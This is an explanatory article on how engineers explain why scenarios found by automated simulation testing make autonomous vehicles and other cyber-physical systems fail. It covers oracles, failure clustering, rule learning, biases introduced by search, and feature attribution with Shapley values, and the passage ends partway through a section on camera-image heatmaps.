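# Explaining why scenarios found by automated testing make an autonomous system fail

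## What does it mean to explain a failure found by automated testing?

Autonomous systems are machines that carry out tasks without a human operator, such as self-driving cars, delivery robots and drones. Most are cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical machinery. Engineers do much of their testing in simulation, where a crash harms nobody and a testing tool can run thousands of situations unattended. The tool returns a list of the runs in which the system failed, usually without the reasons. A failure explanation gives the reason in terms a person can read and check, such as which obstacles, weather conditions or parts of the software contributed to the failure.

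Such explanations meet a practical need. Song, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *In the Driver's Seat*, interviewed nine testing experts at nine companies in six countries. The companies organise much of their testing around scenarios and use simulation for large-scale runs and for rare or dangerous situations. Two experts described certification tests that a company may have to repeat or reschedule after a failure, which makes quick diagnosis important. The sample is small, and the researchers recruited seven of the nine experts through their own contacts. However, *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Song, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar use of scenarios and simulation in the literature.

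### Scenarios, simulators and oracles

A scenario is the full description of one test: the surroundings, the other actors and the task given to the system under test (the software or machine whose failures need explaining). *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) divides the surroundings into elements and parameters. An element, such as a pedestrian or an obstacle, is optional, so the scenario is still complete without it. A parameter, such as the width or curve of a road, can't be removed because it must have some value. The level of rain is also a parameter, and its value is zero when there is no rain.

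Many methods explain a failure by removing things from the scenario and running it again, which works only for elements, such as obstacles. Parameters also affect the elements. In the example that Elimelech and colleagues use, the position of each obstacle is relative to the track, so bending the track moves every obstacle on it. They therefore hold all parameters at their original values, so the parameters become an unstated part of every explanation. For example, "these two obstacles caused the crash" means that they caused it on this particular track.

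Their example is a simulated car on a track with circular obstacles. A neural network receives scans from a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, and sets the car's acceleration and steering. The car must reach the end of the track without a collision. The simulator repeats a loop in which the car's position determines the scan, the network turns the scan into a command, and the command moves the car to a new position. The simulator's main output is a trajectory, a record of the car's position and motion at each moment. They treat the network as a black box, meaning they can run it but not inspect its internals.

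An oracle is the rule that decides whether a trajectory passes or fails. In its simplest form, it is a function that returns 1 if the trajectory satisfies the task and 0 otherwise. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing*, use the word more broadly, for any metric that measures whether a driving system or one of its components misbehaves. The experts whom Song, Gao and colleagues interviewed mentioned comfort and human interventions as well as collisions, so a run may count as a failure even if nobody was hurt. An explanation always depends on the oracle, because the same run may not be a failure under a laxer rule. It also assumes that the scenario determines the outcome, which is not true of flaky tests, whose outcome differs between runs of the same scenario.

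### Finding failures and explaining them

Falsification is the search for a scenario in which the system violates its specification. *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (2020) describes the leading methods as global optimisation over the possible inputs. A score measures how near a run came to failure, such as the smallest gap between the car and an obstacle, and an algorithm chooses the next scenario to bring the system closer to failure. The algorithm may be a genetic algorithm, a tree search or reinforcement learning, or it may rely on a surrogate model, a simple model trained on past runs to predict the outcome without the simulator. Fuzzing is a cruder method that makes random changes to scenarios already tried and keeps the promising ones. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (2024) treats the search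 as a planning problem in which each step pairs a scenario with the trajectory it produced. Elimelech and colleagues used this method to generate the crashes they then explained. A successful search can yield hundreds of failing scenarios. Many of them contain vehicles and pedestrians that have nothing to do with the outcome, because the search selects for failure, not for ease of understanding.

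*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three tasks for safety validation algorithms: finding a failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure. An engineer could have correct results for all three and still not know why the system fails.

Little research addresses that further question. For *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), Shaw, Pennada and colleagues searched for work published between January 2015 and February 2025 on what happens after a test fails. Their search returned 6,641 papers. They screened the 2,000 the database ranked most relevant and kept 15. By comparison, Tang and colleagues collected 181 papers on testing from a shorter period, January 2015 to June 2022. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated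 Driving Systems* (2021) covers 86 papers from 2017 to 2020 on identifying critical scenarios, and Song, Ye and colleagues survey 91 studies on only the use of generative AI in testing.

Shaw and colleagues use "explanation" only for a readable account of why a failure occurred and how it spread through the system, and they count three of the 15 papers under it. Four papers address what they call simplification, which means reducing a scenario or recording to the parts needed to produce the failure. One paper does both, so six papers address at least one of the two. This wider count is more useful because a reduced scenario already partly answers why the failure occurred.

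The ratio of 181 to 15, about twelve to one, is a rough estimate of the gap, though the gap's direction is hardly in doubt. Tang and colleagues include deliberate attacks on sensors and exclude preprints. Shaw and colleagues consider only cars on roads and leave out general research on explaining machine-learning models unless it deals with failures. Neither count covers robots, drones, or anything published after February 2025.

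### What an explanation is about

Suppose a tool has returned 300 failing scenarios. An engineer may want to know why the car crashed in scenario 17, and the answer will cite details of that scenario. She may instead want to know what the 300 have in common that the passing runs lack, and the answer will be a general condition such as "heavy rain and a parked van near a junction". These questions need separate answers, because a condition that fits 290 of the failures may not hold in scenario 17, and the correct explanation of scenario 17 may not apply to any other run.

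Elimelech and colleagues connect the difference to two theories of causation. Type causality concerns general tendencies and uses statistics from many past cases to make predictions, while actual causality concerns what caused one past event. They choose actual causality because they want to explain specific failures, which may be rare and so provide few cases for statistical analysis.

Both questions are about the system as a whole, but an explanation may instead concern one component. Most driving software is a chain of modules: sensing collects the data, perception picks out the road and the other traffic, planning chooses a path, and control turns the path into steering and braking. Shaw and colleagues give the example of a car that fails to stop and hits the vehicle in front. The perception module may not have detected the vehicle, or a misconfigured control module may not have sent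 the signal to brake. The scenario and the collision may be identical in both cases, so even an accurate list of the scenario's relevant elements does not establish which module was at fault. Finding the faulty module is harder still because modules run hundreds or thousands of times in one scenario, and each output affects what the sensors register next. A small error early in the chain may first become visible as a large one at the end.

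### What an explanation is for

*Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between explaining a failure to reproduce it and explaining it to avoid it. Reproducing a failure requires knowing conditions that are sufficient to cause it. Someone can then keep those conditions fixed and vary everything else to collect more failing runs, which is valuable when the original failure took a long search to find. To avoid the failure, they need to know what to change so that it no longer happens.

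Removing two obstacles that are enough to cause a crash may not prevent it, because another group of obstacles remaining in the scenario may also be enough. Yaacov and colleagues conclude that an explanation of what is enough to cause a failure can't be deduced from an explanation of what would prevent it, or the reverse.

They count repair as a form of avoidance, but it differs from removing an obstacle, which makes the test pass and leaves the software unchanged. Removing the obstacle may be enough at the time, for example when a person clears the way for a stuck robot, but the next robot to meet the same arrangement will fail again. Repair means changing the system itself, and a passing variant of the scenario helps with that only indirectly. An engineer can compare the software's internal states in the passing and failing runs and look for where they diverge. The repair may still take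 considerable work. Shaw and colleagues cite an earlier study of bugs in driving software, in which repairs modified an average of 104 lines of code.

### Why "the car crashed" is too coarse

All these aims require a way to tell whether a changed scenario still produces the same failure, and an oracle that returns only pass or fail cannot do this. In one of the simulated runs that Elimelech and colleagues show, the car crashes on a track with several obstacles. When they removed the second obstacle and ran the simulation again, the car crashed into a different obstacle. A pass/fail oracle gives both runs the same verdict, so a method that relied on it would conclude that the remaining obstacles explain the original crash, when they actually explain the new one.

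The other extreme, requiring the whole trajectory to stay the same, is too strict because trajectories vary continuously. Removing almost any obstacle the car has sensed shifts its path by a few centimetres, so almost every change would count as a new outcome and only the entire scenario could explain the failure.

The solution is to sort failures into types, which are classes of runs that count as the same failure. Elimelech and colleagues type collisions by the obstacle that the car hits. Yaacov and colleagues build this into the oracle, which returns 1 if the car completes the task and −*i* if it crashes on or close to obstacle number *i*. The user has to choose the classes, and the choice affects the explanation. For example, typing by obstacle groups a gentle scrape with a head-on impact if the car hit the same obstacle in both. With hundreds of failing runs, the sorting also becomes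 a task for grouping algorithms.

A change can remove one type of failure and cause another. For example, removing an obstacle may end the crash at obstacle 6 but cause one at obstacle 7, which leaves the car no safer. Checking that the original type of failure has disappeared is the right test for reproduction, but for avoidance one must also check that the changed run passes. Removing the obstacle that the car hits also trivially ends a crash into that obstacle. Yaacov and colleagues regard such an explanation as uninteresting, and in their experiments they keep that obstacle fixed so that the algorithm has to look for others.

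In the same pair of runs, the car crashed before its lidar had registered the third and fourth obstacles. An obstacle that the system never sensed cannot have influenced its decisions, so, as a second restriction, Elimelech and colleagues allow only observed elements in an explanation.

### A toy example

A small invented example illustrates the difficulty. A track has four removable obstacles, A, B, C and D, and a barrier beside its exit. The barrier is part of the track, so it is a fixed parameter. The car hits the barrier exactly when B is present with A, C or both, written B ∧ (A ∨ C). Obstacle D has no effect. In every other arrangement the car finishes the course, so there is only one failure type.

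Four obstacles, A, B, C and D, can each be present or absent, which gives 2⁴ = 16 arrangements. The car fails in the six arrangements that contain B and at least one of A and C, whether or not D is present. The original failing scenario has all four obstacles, and the table shows the effect of removing some of them.

| Removed | Still on the track | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | A, B, C, D | hits the exit barrier |
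| A | B, C, D | hits the exit barrier |
| B | A, C, D | finishes |
| C | A, B, D | hits the exit barrier |
| D | A, B, C | hits the exit barrier |
| A and C | B, D | finishes |

An engineer who removes one obstacle at a time will find that only B makes a difference, and she will wrongly conclude that A and C are as irrelevant as D. The car finishes if both A and C are removed, whereas D makes no difference whichever other obstacles are present. Removing only A or only C cannot reveal this because each can substitute for the other.

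Here the rule is known in advance, but a tester has only the runs, and a complete table soon requires too many of them. The largest scenarios among the 32 crashes that Elimelech and colleagues explained have 15 obstacles, which gives 32,768 possible arrangements. A complete table also would not identify a faulty component. The table for the rule B ∧ (A ∨ C) would be the same whether the perception module loses the barrier among the clutter or the planning module leaves too little room for the last turn.

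## Which conditions do the failing scenarios share?

A tester who cannot complete the table of arrangements can still compare the runs she has. Testers look for shared conditions in two ways. They group similar failures, so that a crash the search has produced a hundred times counts as one problem. They also fit a simple model that separates failing runs from passing ones, then inspect the model to find the conditions.

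### Grouping similar failures

Search tools return many near-copies of the same crash, because a small change to a failing scenario usually leaves it failing. *Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) addresses this in tests of two car controllers on a simulated two-lane road, where a program trained to provoke collisions drives the only other car. The researchers first discard collisions in which the other car broke a safe-distance rule, for example by cutting in too close.

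To remove near-copies, the researchers describe each remaining failure with 24 numbers, which give the relative positions and speeds of the two cars over the last eight time steps before impact. Two failures count as duplicates if the distance between their lists of numbers is below a threshold, which the researchers calibrated by hand on about 100 similar and distinct scenarios. Setting the threshold too high does more harm than setting it too low, because it deletes rare failures before anyone sees them instead of leaving copies in the list. A run can last 40 steps and the comparison covers only the last eight, so a crash with an unusual beginning can look like a copy of an ordinary one if the final approach is the same.

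To group the failures, the tool turns each trace into a coarser sequence of event codes, one per time step: 6 when the other car cuts in ahead, 7 when it brakes in the same lane, 0 when nothing notable happens and 999 for the collision. A cut-in followed by braking and a crash might be coded as 0, 0, 0, 6, 0, 0, 7, 7, 999. The distance between two sequences is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. The tool links each failure to its nearest neighbours, and the Leiden algorithm divides the resulting network into groups with many links inside and few between them. About 200 distinct failures per controller fell into about 12 patterns. After watching the recordings, Humeniuk and colleagues traced the main patterns to unsafe lane changes by the tested car and to its failure to brake for a slowing car ahead.

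Event codes make traces comparable but discard magnitudes. All braking above a minimum deceleration gets the same code, whether gentle or violent, so a group can merge failures that need different repairs. The edit distance can also separate failures that belong together. In the sequence above, lengthening the pause between the cut-in and the braking by two time steps takes two edits, while replacing the 6 with a 0, which makes it a crash without any cut-in, takes only one. The codes can also be ambiguous, because the tool adds them when two events fall in the same time step. A side-on lane change by the tested car (1) plus braking in the same lane (7) gives 8, which is also the code for braking in a different lane.

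The Leiden algorithm puts every failure in some group, so a one-off crash is grouped with the failures it most resembles. The number of groups depends partly on the researchers, who tuned the method until its output matched a reference set of about 100 scenarios in seven groups. A finer reference set would probably have produced more than 12 patterns. Researchers face similar choices when they cluster heatmaps of images that a neural network gets wrong.

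These groups also leave out the passing runs, so they can't show whether a condition is more common in failing runs than in passing ones. For example, a cut-in followed by braking may precede many crashes but be just as common in runs where the car stopped in time.

### From labelled runs to a rule

The tester describes every scenario by the same features, such as the starting gap, the speed and the rain level, and adds the oracle's pass or fail verdict. A decision-tree algorithm then tries each possible cut-off for each feature and keeps the split that best separates failing from passing runs. It repeats this within each part until nearly all the runs in a part have the same verdict or the part is too small to divide. The final parts are the leaves of the tree, and the conditions on the path to a mostly failing leaf form a rule.

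The four-obstacle example, in which the car crashes when B is present with A, C or both, illustrates the procedure. The best first split of the 16 arrangements is on B, because all eight arrangements without B pass and six of the eight with it fail. Splitting those eight on A gives four arrangements with A, which all fail, and four without it. A split on C then separates the two of these four that fail, which contain C, from the two that pass. The two failing leaves give the rules "B and A" and "B and C, with A absent", which together cover every failure and don't include D. The absence of A doesn't contribute to the crash, and is in the second rule only because the algorithm split on A before C.

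Trees also tend to repeat the same conditions in several branches. Partly for this reason, Jodat, Chandar and colleagues (2023) prefer algorithms that learn rules directly (*Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures*). In their experiments, trees produced 40% more rules and 10% more conditions than a direct rule learner.

Another invented example shows how to measure a rule's quality. Out of 200 scenarios, 50 fail. The learner returns the rule "gap under 8 m and speed over 15 m/s", which covers 40 scenarios, and 36 of those fail.

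| | Fail | Pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule holds | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Rule does not hold | 14 | 146 | 160 |
| All scenarios | 50 | 150 | 200 |

Precision is the share of covered scenarios that fail, 36/40 = 0.90. Recall is the share of failures that the rule covers, 36/50 = 0.72. The base rate of failure is 50/200 = 0.25, so scenarios under the rule fail 0.90/0.25 = 3.6 times as often as scenarios in general.

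A rule can easily score well on just one of these measures. The rule "speed over 0" probably has a recall of 1, and a rule narrow enough to fit a single crash has a precision of 1. The figures are also optimistic, because the learner chose the cut-offs of 8 m and 15 m/s to suit these 200 runs. An unbiased estimate requires testing the rule on runs the learner did not use. The 14 failures outside the rule still need an explanation, which may not involve gaps or speed.

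### Using the rules to direct the search

A tester can learn rules while the search is still running. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues combined search and rule learning in 2018 to test an emergency-braking system that detects pedestrians with a camera. *Automated Testing of Autonomous Driving Assistance Systems* (Briand, 2018) presents the method, which Briand helped to develop. The tool runs an initial set of scenarios, labels each one critical or not, and fits a decision tree. A genetic algorithm then creates new scenarios only inside the critical leaves, and the tool adds them to the set and refits the tree. This cycle repeats.

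Of the 1,200 initial scenarios, 21% were critical. Splitting them by the pedestrian's speed, at 7.2 km/h, gave one group of 564 scenarios, 41% of them critical, and another of 636, 2% of them critical. Further splits on walking direction and road shape isolated a leaf of 230 scenarios, 69% of them critical. That leaf contained less than a fifth of all the scenarios but about 63% of the critical ones. The combined method also found 78% more distinct critical scenarios than the same genetic algorithm without the trees. Briand says the resulting conditions can be used to debug the system or the simulator, choose better hardware, and warn drivers about situations that the system handles badly.

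Alhazen (Kampmann et al., 2020) applies a similar cycle to programs that take structured text as input. It derives the features from a grammar of the input format. The tool creates new tests for every path in the decision tree, including paths that predict a pass, so the tests are more likely to reveal a wrong condition.

Jodat and colleagues adapted Alhazen to numerical inputs and compared it with their own method on an aircraft autopilot and a network controller. Alhazen's trees had an average precision of 73% and a recall of 83%, compared with 76% and 85% for trees fitted to data from their method. The difference is small, and Alhazen was not designed for numerical inputs.

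### Failures that are not the system's fault

A rule may correctly describe when a system fails without revealing a defect. For example, an autopilot that must climb to a given altitude will fail if the pilot keeps the nose down. Jodat and colleagues call this a spurious failure, one that occurs because the test violates an assumption about how people will use the system. Developers often leave such assumptions unwritten, so testers can't filter out the violations beforehand. They can instead learn rules from the failures and ask an expert which rules describe unfair tests.

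Learning good rules takes many runs, and one run of the network controller took about 4.5 minutes. Jodat and colleagues therefore used surrogate models to predict most outcomes. Their tool trains seven types of surrogate at once and uses whichever is currently most accurate. If a prediction is so close to the pass/fail line that the surrogate's usual error could reverse it, the tool runs the simulator instead. On 12 requirements with fast simulations, where the researchers could check every prediction, an average of 1.43% of the labels were wrong.

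On fresh, randomly generated inputs, the rules had an average precision of 72% and recall of 88% across 16 requirements, compared with 57% and 83% for rules from purely random testing. So even with the better method, more than a quarter of the predicted failures were passes, on average.

For the expert check, they kept only rules under which every test in the data had failed. Of the 56 such rules for the autopilot, 47 describe spurious failures, according to the aircraft's handbook. In one of these, the aircraft misses its target altitude when the nose points down by at least 28 degrees and the throttle stays at or below 0.1 for the first 300 seconds. The other nine may describe real faults, or failures that are spurious in a way only someone with more expertise could recognise. Spurious rules can also be useful, since the designers could turn the nose-down rule into a safeguard against pilot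 error.

An engineer with more than 25 years' experience approved all seven rules for the network controller, which divides bandwidth among eight classes of traffic. One rule surprised him. It predicts poor call quality when classes 5, 6 and 7 together exceed 75% of their combined maximum. Inspecting the source code showed that these classes have priority over the rest, which explains why their joint use matters.

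That inspection of the source code mattered because the researchers had tried 248 feature sets, including every possible sum of two or more classes, and kept the two that gave reliably accurate rules. With so many attempts, some sums may fit the data by luck. The search through features could not have influenced the source code, so the code provided independent evidence.

The features also limit what a learner can find. An ordinary decision tree compares one variable at a time with a constant, so it can't express a limit on a sum unless someone supplies the sum as a feature. Gaaloul, Menghi and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Genetic Programming and Model Checking to Generate Environment Assumptions*, met this problem with a satellite's attitude controller, which keeps the satellite pointing in the right direction. One requirement holds only while a ten-term expression, made up of rotation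 speeds and the angular momentum of a wheel, stays between −1 and 1. Their tool, EPIcuRus, originally used decision trees and could produce only limits on individual variables.

EPIcuRus searches for a condition on the inputs under which the system meets its requirement, rather than a rule for when it fails. It generates tests, fits a decision tree to the results and passes the proposed condition to a model checker, a program that tries to prove a property for all possible inputs. If the proof fails, the tool generates more tests and tries again. The 2021 version replaces the decision tree with genetic programming, which evolves formulas by mutating and recombining them. It found a provably sufficient condition in 31 of 32 combinations of requirement and input type, compared with 26 for decision trees and 22 for random search.

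A proof that covers every input is stronger evidence than any score on a sample of runs, but the method has limits. The model checker needs access to the system's internals, so the method does not work on a black box. It could not load the full satellite model, only the attitude controller, and only after engineers had replaced 19 blocks by hand. The model checker also tends to fail on complex conditions, so Gaaloul and colleagues had to choose between simple conditions with a proof and conditions close to the engineers' own without one. Inputs that meet a proven condition always pass, but some of the other inputs fail and others may pass, so the condition only partly explains the failures.

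### Rules about events over time

The features so far mostly describe how a scenario is set up, but many failures depend on when something happens, which a single number describes poorly. Signal temporal logic is a formal language for timing conditions, with operators such as "always" and "eventually" over a stated period. In 2018, Lee and colleagues used temporal-logic conditions as the splits in a decision tree to sort simulated aircraft encounters.

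Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles*, instead evolve a single temporal-logic formula that describes a failure. They start with 1,000 random formulas and improve them over 30 generations. To score a formula, the program generates runs that satisfy it and draws everything the formula doesn't specify from a probability model of traffic and sensor noise. It then checks how many runs end in a collision and how likely those collisions are. The tested car either turns left across oncoming traffic or approaches a pedestrian crossing. For comparison, the researchers also sample disturbances from a distribution that makes rare events more common.

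| Situation | Evolved description | Failure rate under the description | Failure rate in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn, slow oncoming car | The oncoming car accelerates hard in the first two time steps | 96.8% | 0.8% |
| Left turn, fast and distant oncoming car | The oncoming car signals a turn or brakes hard in the first two time steps | 16.4% | 0.18% |
| Crossing, little sensor noise | The pedestrian keeps one exact acceleration throughout | 100% | 13% |
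| Crossing, strong sensor noise | The pedestrian keeps one exact acceleration, with one exact error in the measured speed | 100% | 8% |

The left-turn results are more informative. In the first situation, the car normally completes its turn before the oncoming car arrives. Making the oncoming car accelerate early in otherwise random runs causes nearly all of them to fail, which suggests that the turning car commits to the turn based on the other car's initial speed. In the second situation, about five out of six runs that fit the description pass, so the description leaves out some condition necessary for the collision.

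The perfect scores at the crossing are less impressive than they look because the description can be very narrow. With little sensor noise, it fixes the pedestrian's acceleration at 0.019 m/s² in one direction and −0.026 m/s² in the other for the whole run, which comes close to specifying a single crash. The failure rates in the table measure precision, and the search rewards likely failures but not coverage, so a description may account for only a small share of the ways the car can fail.

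### Comparing two versions of a system

Companies update driving software often, and an engineer may mainly want to know why the new version fails where the old one did not. Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach*, describe CoCoMagic, a tool for investigating this. It relies on expected relations between two runs, for example that the car should drive more slowly when the weather changes from sunny to rainy. It searches for a scenario and a change to it for which one version violates the relation much more than the other.

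The researchers then use RuleFit to explain the differences. This method trains many decision trees, turns their branches into rules and fits a linear model that gives most of the rules a weight of zero. Unlike a pass/fail tree, it gives each difference a direction and a size. A positive weight means that the new version does worse under the rule, and the number estimates by how much. They applied RuleFit to 2,236 pairs of a scenario and a change, of which 1,321 produced a difference between two versions of a driving system called InterFuser. It returned an average of 29 rules with about two conditions each. A random forest, which combines many trees without reducing them to a short list, was slightly more accurate (a mean error of 0.401 against 0.439) but had about 1,010 branches.

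In 498 of 500 repetitions, at least one rule covered each of the 1,321 differences. This is a weak test because it measures coverage and not precision, so rules that were true of all 2,236 pairs would do just as well.

The most important rule in one repetition has three conditions. In the original run, the car is less than 23.78 m to the left of its starting point in the third quarter of its path, and the scene contains at most 16 static objects. In the changed run, the car is less than 68.73 m to the left midway. Yousefizadeh and colleagues suggest that the car may have turned left or changed lanes, but a car driving straight ahead also meets both position conditions. The rule covers 71% of the cases and adds 0.492 to the predicted difference, which is only slightly more than the model's average error. The car's position during a run also depends on how the software drives, so it may be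 a result of the changed behaviour as well as a condition for it.

### Accurate rules that do not identify a cause

The learner can only report which features correlate with failure in its runs. When two features also correlate with each other, it may pick the wrong one. The way a tester defines scenarios can create such correlations. In the emergency-braking tests that Briand describes, a scenario without fog must have a visibility of 300 m and no fog colour. If fog confuses the camera, the rule "the fog has a colour" will be exactly as accurate as the rule "there is fog", so the data can't show which is right. If the cause is missing from the features, the learner can only report features that correlate with it.

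The search also creates more false associations. Suppose a genetic search begins with 100 random scenarios, ten of them in rain. Four of the dry scenarios crash, and one of the rainy ones crashes because the gap was short. The search selects that rainy scenario and derives 100 new ones from it, all of which inherit both the rain and the short gap, and 45 of them crash. Across all 200 scenarios, the failure rate is now 42% in rain (46 of 110) and 4% in dry weather (4 of 90). A rule learner would accept rain as a strong condition for failure, although rain caused none of the crashes.

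Briand's two trees show how much a search can change the data. As the set grew from 1,200 scenarios to 3,367, the critical share doubled from 21% to 42%, although the braking system had not changed. The best leaf rose from 69% critical to 83%, but fell from 3.3 times the base rate to 2.0 times, so a precision figure means little without the base rate of its set. The pedestrian's speed was the first split in the original tree but does not appear in the later one, probably because the search added scenarios on only one side of that split, so speed separated an ever smaller part of the set. Someone who saw only the later tree would have no reason to suspect that the pedestrian's speed matters.

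### Testing both sides of a rule

The tester can address this by creating new scenarios, independently of the search, on both sides of the rule's boundary. For the rule "gap under 8 m and speed over 15 m/s", she could run 100 scenarios with a gap between 7 and 8 m and 100 with a gap between 8 and 9 m, keeping the speed above 15 m/s in both sets and drawing everything else at random from the same ranges. If 80 fail in the first set and 30 in the second, the difference is 50 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 12, which is good evidence that the gap matters. If 55 and 52 fail, the difference of 3 points is well within the margin of about 14, and the gap may be in the rule only because of how the search worked. She then tests speed the same way.

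Giving all the other features random values breaks the associations that the search created. In the rain example, fresh runs with and without rain would have similar failure rates, so the rule would no longer hold. Associations built into a scenario's definition are harder to break, because no sample can contain coloured fog in clear air. A small difference in failure rate at the boundary also does not prove that a feature is harmless. If the risk rises gradually as the gap shrinks, scenarios at 7.5 and 8.5 m will fail at similar rates, so the tester should also compare 4 m with 12 m. Running each scenario twice with only the gap changed can make the comparison more sensitive. Some tools infer assertions about the system from such near-identical pairs of failing and passing runs.

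Existing tools do parts of this. Corso and Kochenderfer generate new runs that fit their descriptions, but not a matching set just outside them. Jodat and colleagues tested two algorithms that concentrate new runs near the boundary between passing and failing. The resulting rules averaged 64% and 62% precision, better than the 57% from random testing but below the 72% from the surrogate method, which covers more of the input space. They aimed to place the boundary more accurately, but a rule can do that and still use the wrong feature to describe it.

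The running time depends on the simulator. Two conditions with 100 runs on each side make 400 runs. These would take a little over three hours on Jodat and colleagues' autopilot, at half a minute per run, and 30 hours on their network controller.

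## How much does each feature of a scenario contribute to the failure?

A rule such as "gap under 8 m and speed over 15 m/s" gives conditions for failure but doesn't show how much each one mattered in a particular crash. Feature attribution scores each feature of a scenario, which may be an obstacle, a parameter or a pixel of a camera image, by its contribution to the outcome. A ranked list of scores is quick to read, but its meaning depends on how the method defines a contribution when several features act together.

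### The Shapley value

The most common definition of a feature's contribution comes from game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a group's earnings among its members. If the members join one at a time, the earnings rise by some amount when each one joins. A member's Shapley value is the average of that rise over all possible orders of joining.

For a failing scenario, the members are the removable elements and the "earnings" are the failure. Let v(S) be 1 if the car crashes with only the elements in the set S on the track, and 0 if it does not. If N is the set of all n elements, the score of element i is

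φᵢ = Σ over all S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the elements in S come before i. The second is the change in outcome from adding i to S.

In the four-obstacle example, the car crashes when B is present with A, C or both. Obstacle D never changes the outcome, so its score is 0, which leaves six orderings of A, B and C to check.

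| Order of arrival | Obstacle whose arrival brings the crash |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | B |
| A, C, B | B |
| B, A, C | A |
| B, C, A | C |
| C, A, B | B |
| C, B, A | B |

Adding B triggers the crash in four of the six orders, so B scores 2/3. A and C each trigger it in one order and score 1/6. Including D increases the number of orders to 24 but leaves these scores unchanged. The scores always add up to the difference between the outcome with all elements and the outcome with none, which is 1 here. This property is called completeness. The scores also improve on removing one obstacle at a time, which wrongly made A and C look as harmless as D.

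You can't tell from the scores that A and C can replace each other. Suppose a second car crashes when B is present, or when A and C are both present, written B ∨ (A ∧ C). Going through the six orders again gives the same scores as before: B 2/3, A 1/6 and C 1/6. But removing B saves only the first car, because A and C still make the second one crash. The scores match because swapping "and" with "or" in such a rule never changes its Shapley values. Each order under the new rule gives the same result as the reversed order under the old one.

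A further score for each pair of elements can separate the two cars. It compares the effect of adding both elements with the sum of their separate effects, and averages this over the arrangements of the rest. For A and C it is −1/2 under the first rule, where they are substitutes, and +1/2 under the second, where they need each other. A scenario with 15 obstacles has 105 such pairs, so the list soon stops being short. (The degree of responsibility, which depends on how many elements one must remove to prevent the failure, also tells the two cars apart.)

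Computing the scores exactly requires one run for every subset of obstacles, which for 15 obstacles takes about 11 days at half a minute per run. A tester can instead estimate the scores from 200 random orders of the obstacles, which requires at most 2,800 new runs and takes less than a day. If adding obstacles never prevents a crash, the standard error of each score is then at most 0.035. This is precise enough to distinguish a score of 0.5 from 0.2, but not 0.10 from 0.07.

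### When a model replaces the simulator

Testers can avoid most of these runs by querying a surrogate model instead. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), applies the Shapley formula to a trained model's prediction. LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), makes many variants of one input and collects the model's predictions for them. It then fits a linear model to those predictions, giving the most weight to the variants closest to the original input, and uses the coefficients as the scores.

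With either method, the scores explain the surrogate's predictions, which may not match the system's behavior. In the earlier example of a biased search, a surrogate trained on the runs would predict failure from rain, although rain caused none of the crashes. SHAP would then give rain a high score, which would accurately describe the surrogate. The Shapley formula also requires predictions for scenarios with most elements missing. A search for crashes rarely produces such scenarios, so the surrogate is likely to be least reliable on them.

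Parameters such as speed raise another difficulty, because they cannot be removed from a scenario. The method must instead replace them with reference values, called a baseline, and the choice of baseline affects the scores. Suppose the car crashes exactly when the gap is under 8 m and the speed is over 15 m/s, and the failing run had a gap of 5 m and a speed of 20 m/s. With a baseline of 12 m and 10 m/s, the crash needs both changes, so gap and speed score 1/2 each. With a baseline of 12 m and 18 m/s, the gap scores 1 and the speed 0, because the baseline speed was already high enough for a crash. Both results are correct, but they compare the crash with different runs. SHAP usually averages over a background set of runs instead of using one baseline. If that set comes from a search that favoured high speeds, the score for speed will shrink.

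Correlated features force a similar choice. In the braking tests described earlier, a scenario has a fog colour exactly when it has fog. Suppose one scenario in five has fog, and a surrogate predicts failure exactly when there is fog and ignores the colour. For a foggy scenario, there are two ways to fill in the features outside the set S:

- The interventional version draws them independently of the features in S. Fixing the colour then leaves the predicted failure rate at 0.2, so fog scores 0.8 and colour 0.
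- The conditional version draws them from scenarios that match the features in S. Fixing the colour now implies fog and raises the prediction to 1, so fog and colour score 0.4 each.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2020), in *Feature Relevance Quantification in Explainable AI*, defend the interventional version because an attribution should measure the effect of changing the model's input. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2021), in *Explaining Individual Predictions When Features Are Dependent*, prefer the conditional version because the interventional one evaluates the model on combinations that never occur, such as coloured fog in clear air. The interventional version seems better suited to failure analysis, since conditional scores might lead an engineer to spend a day investigating the fog's colour. But its scores depend partly on the model's predictions for impossible scenarios, which no simulator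 run can check.

### Heatmaps of camera images

When a neural network analyses camera images, the features are pixels, and a heatmap displays their scores as colours. One common way to compute them is layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts from the network's output and redistributes that number backwards through the layers until it reaches the image. A neuron i receives relevance from the neurons k in the layer above it:

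Rᵢ = Σₖ ( zᵢₖ / Σⱼ zⱼₖ ) Rₖ

Here zᵢₖ is neuron i's contribution to neuron k, for instance neuron i's activation multiplied by the weight of the connection, and j runs over all the neurons in i's layer. The procedure produces a heatmap for every internal layer and for the image.

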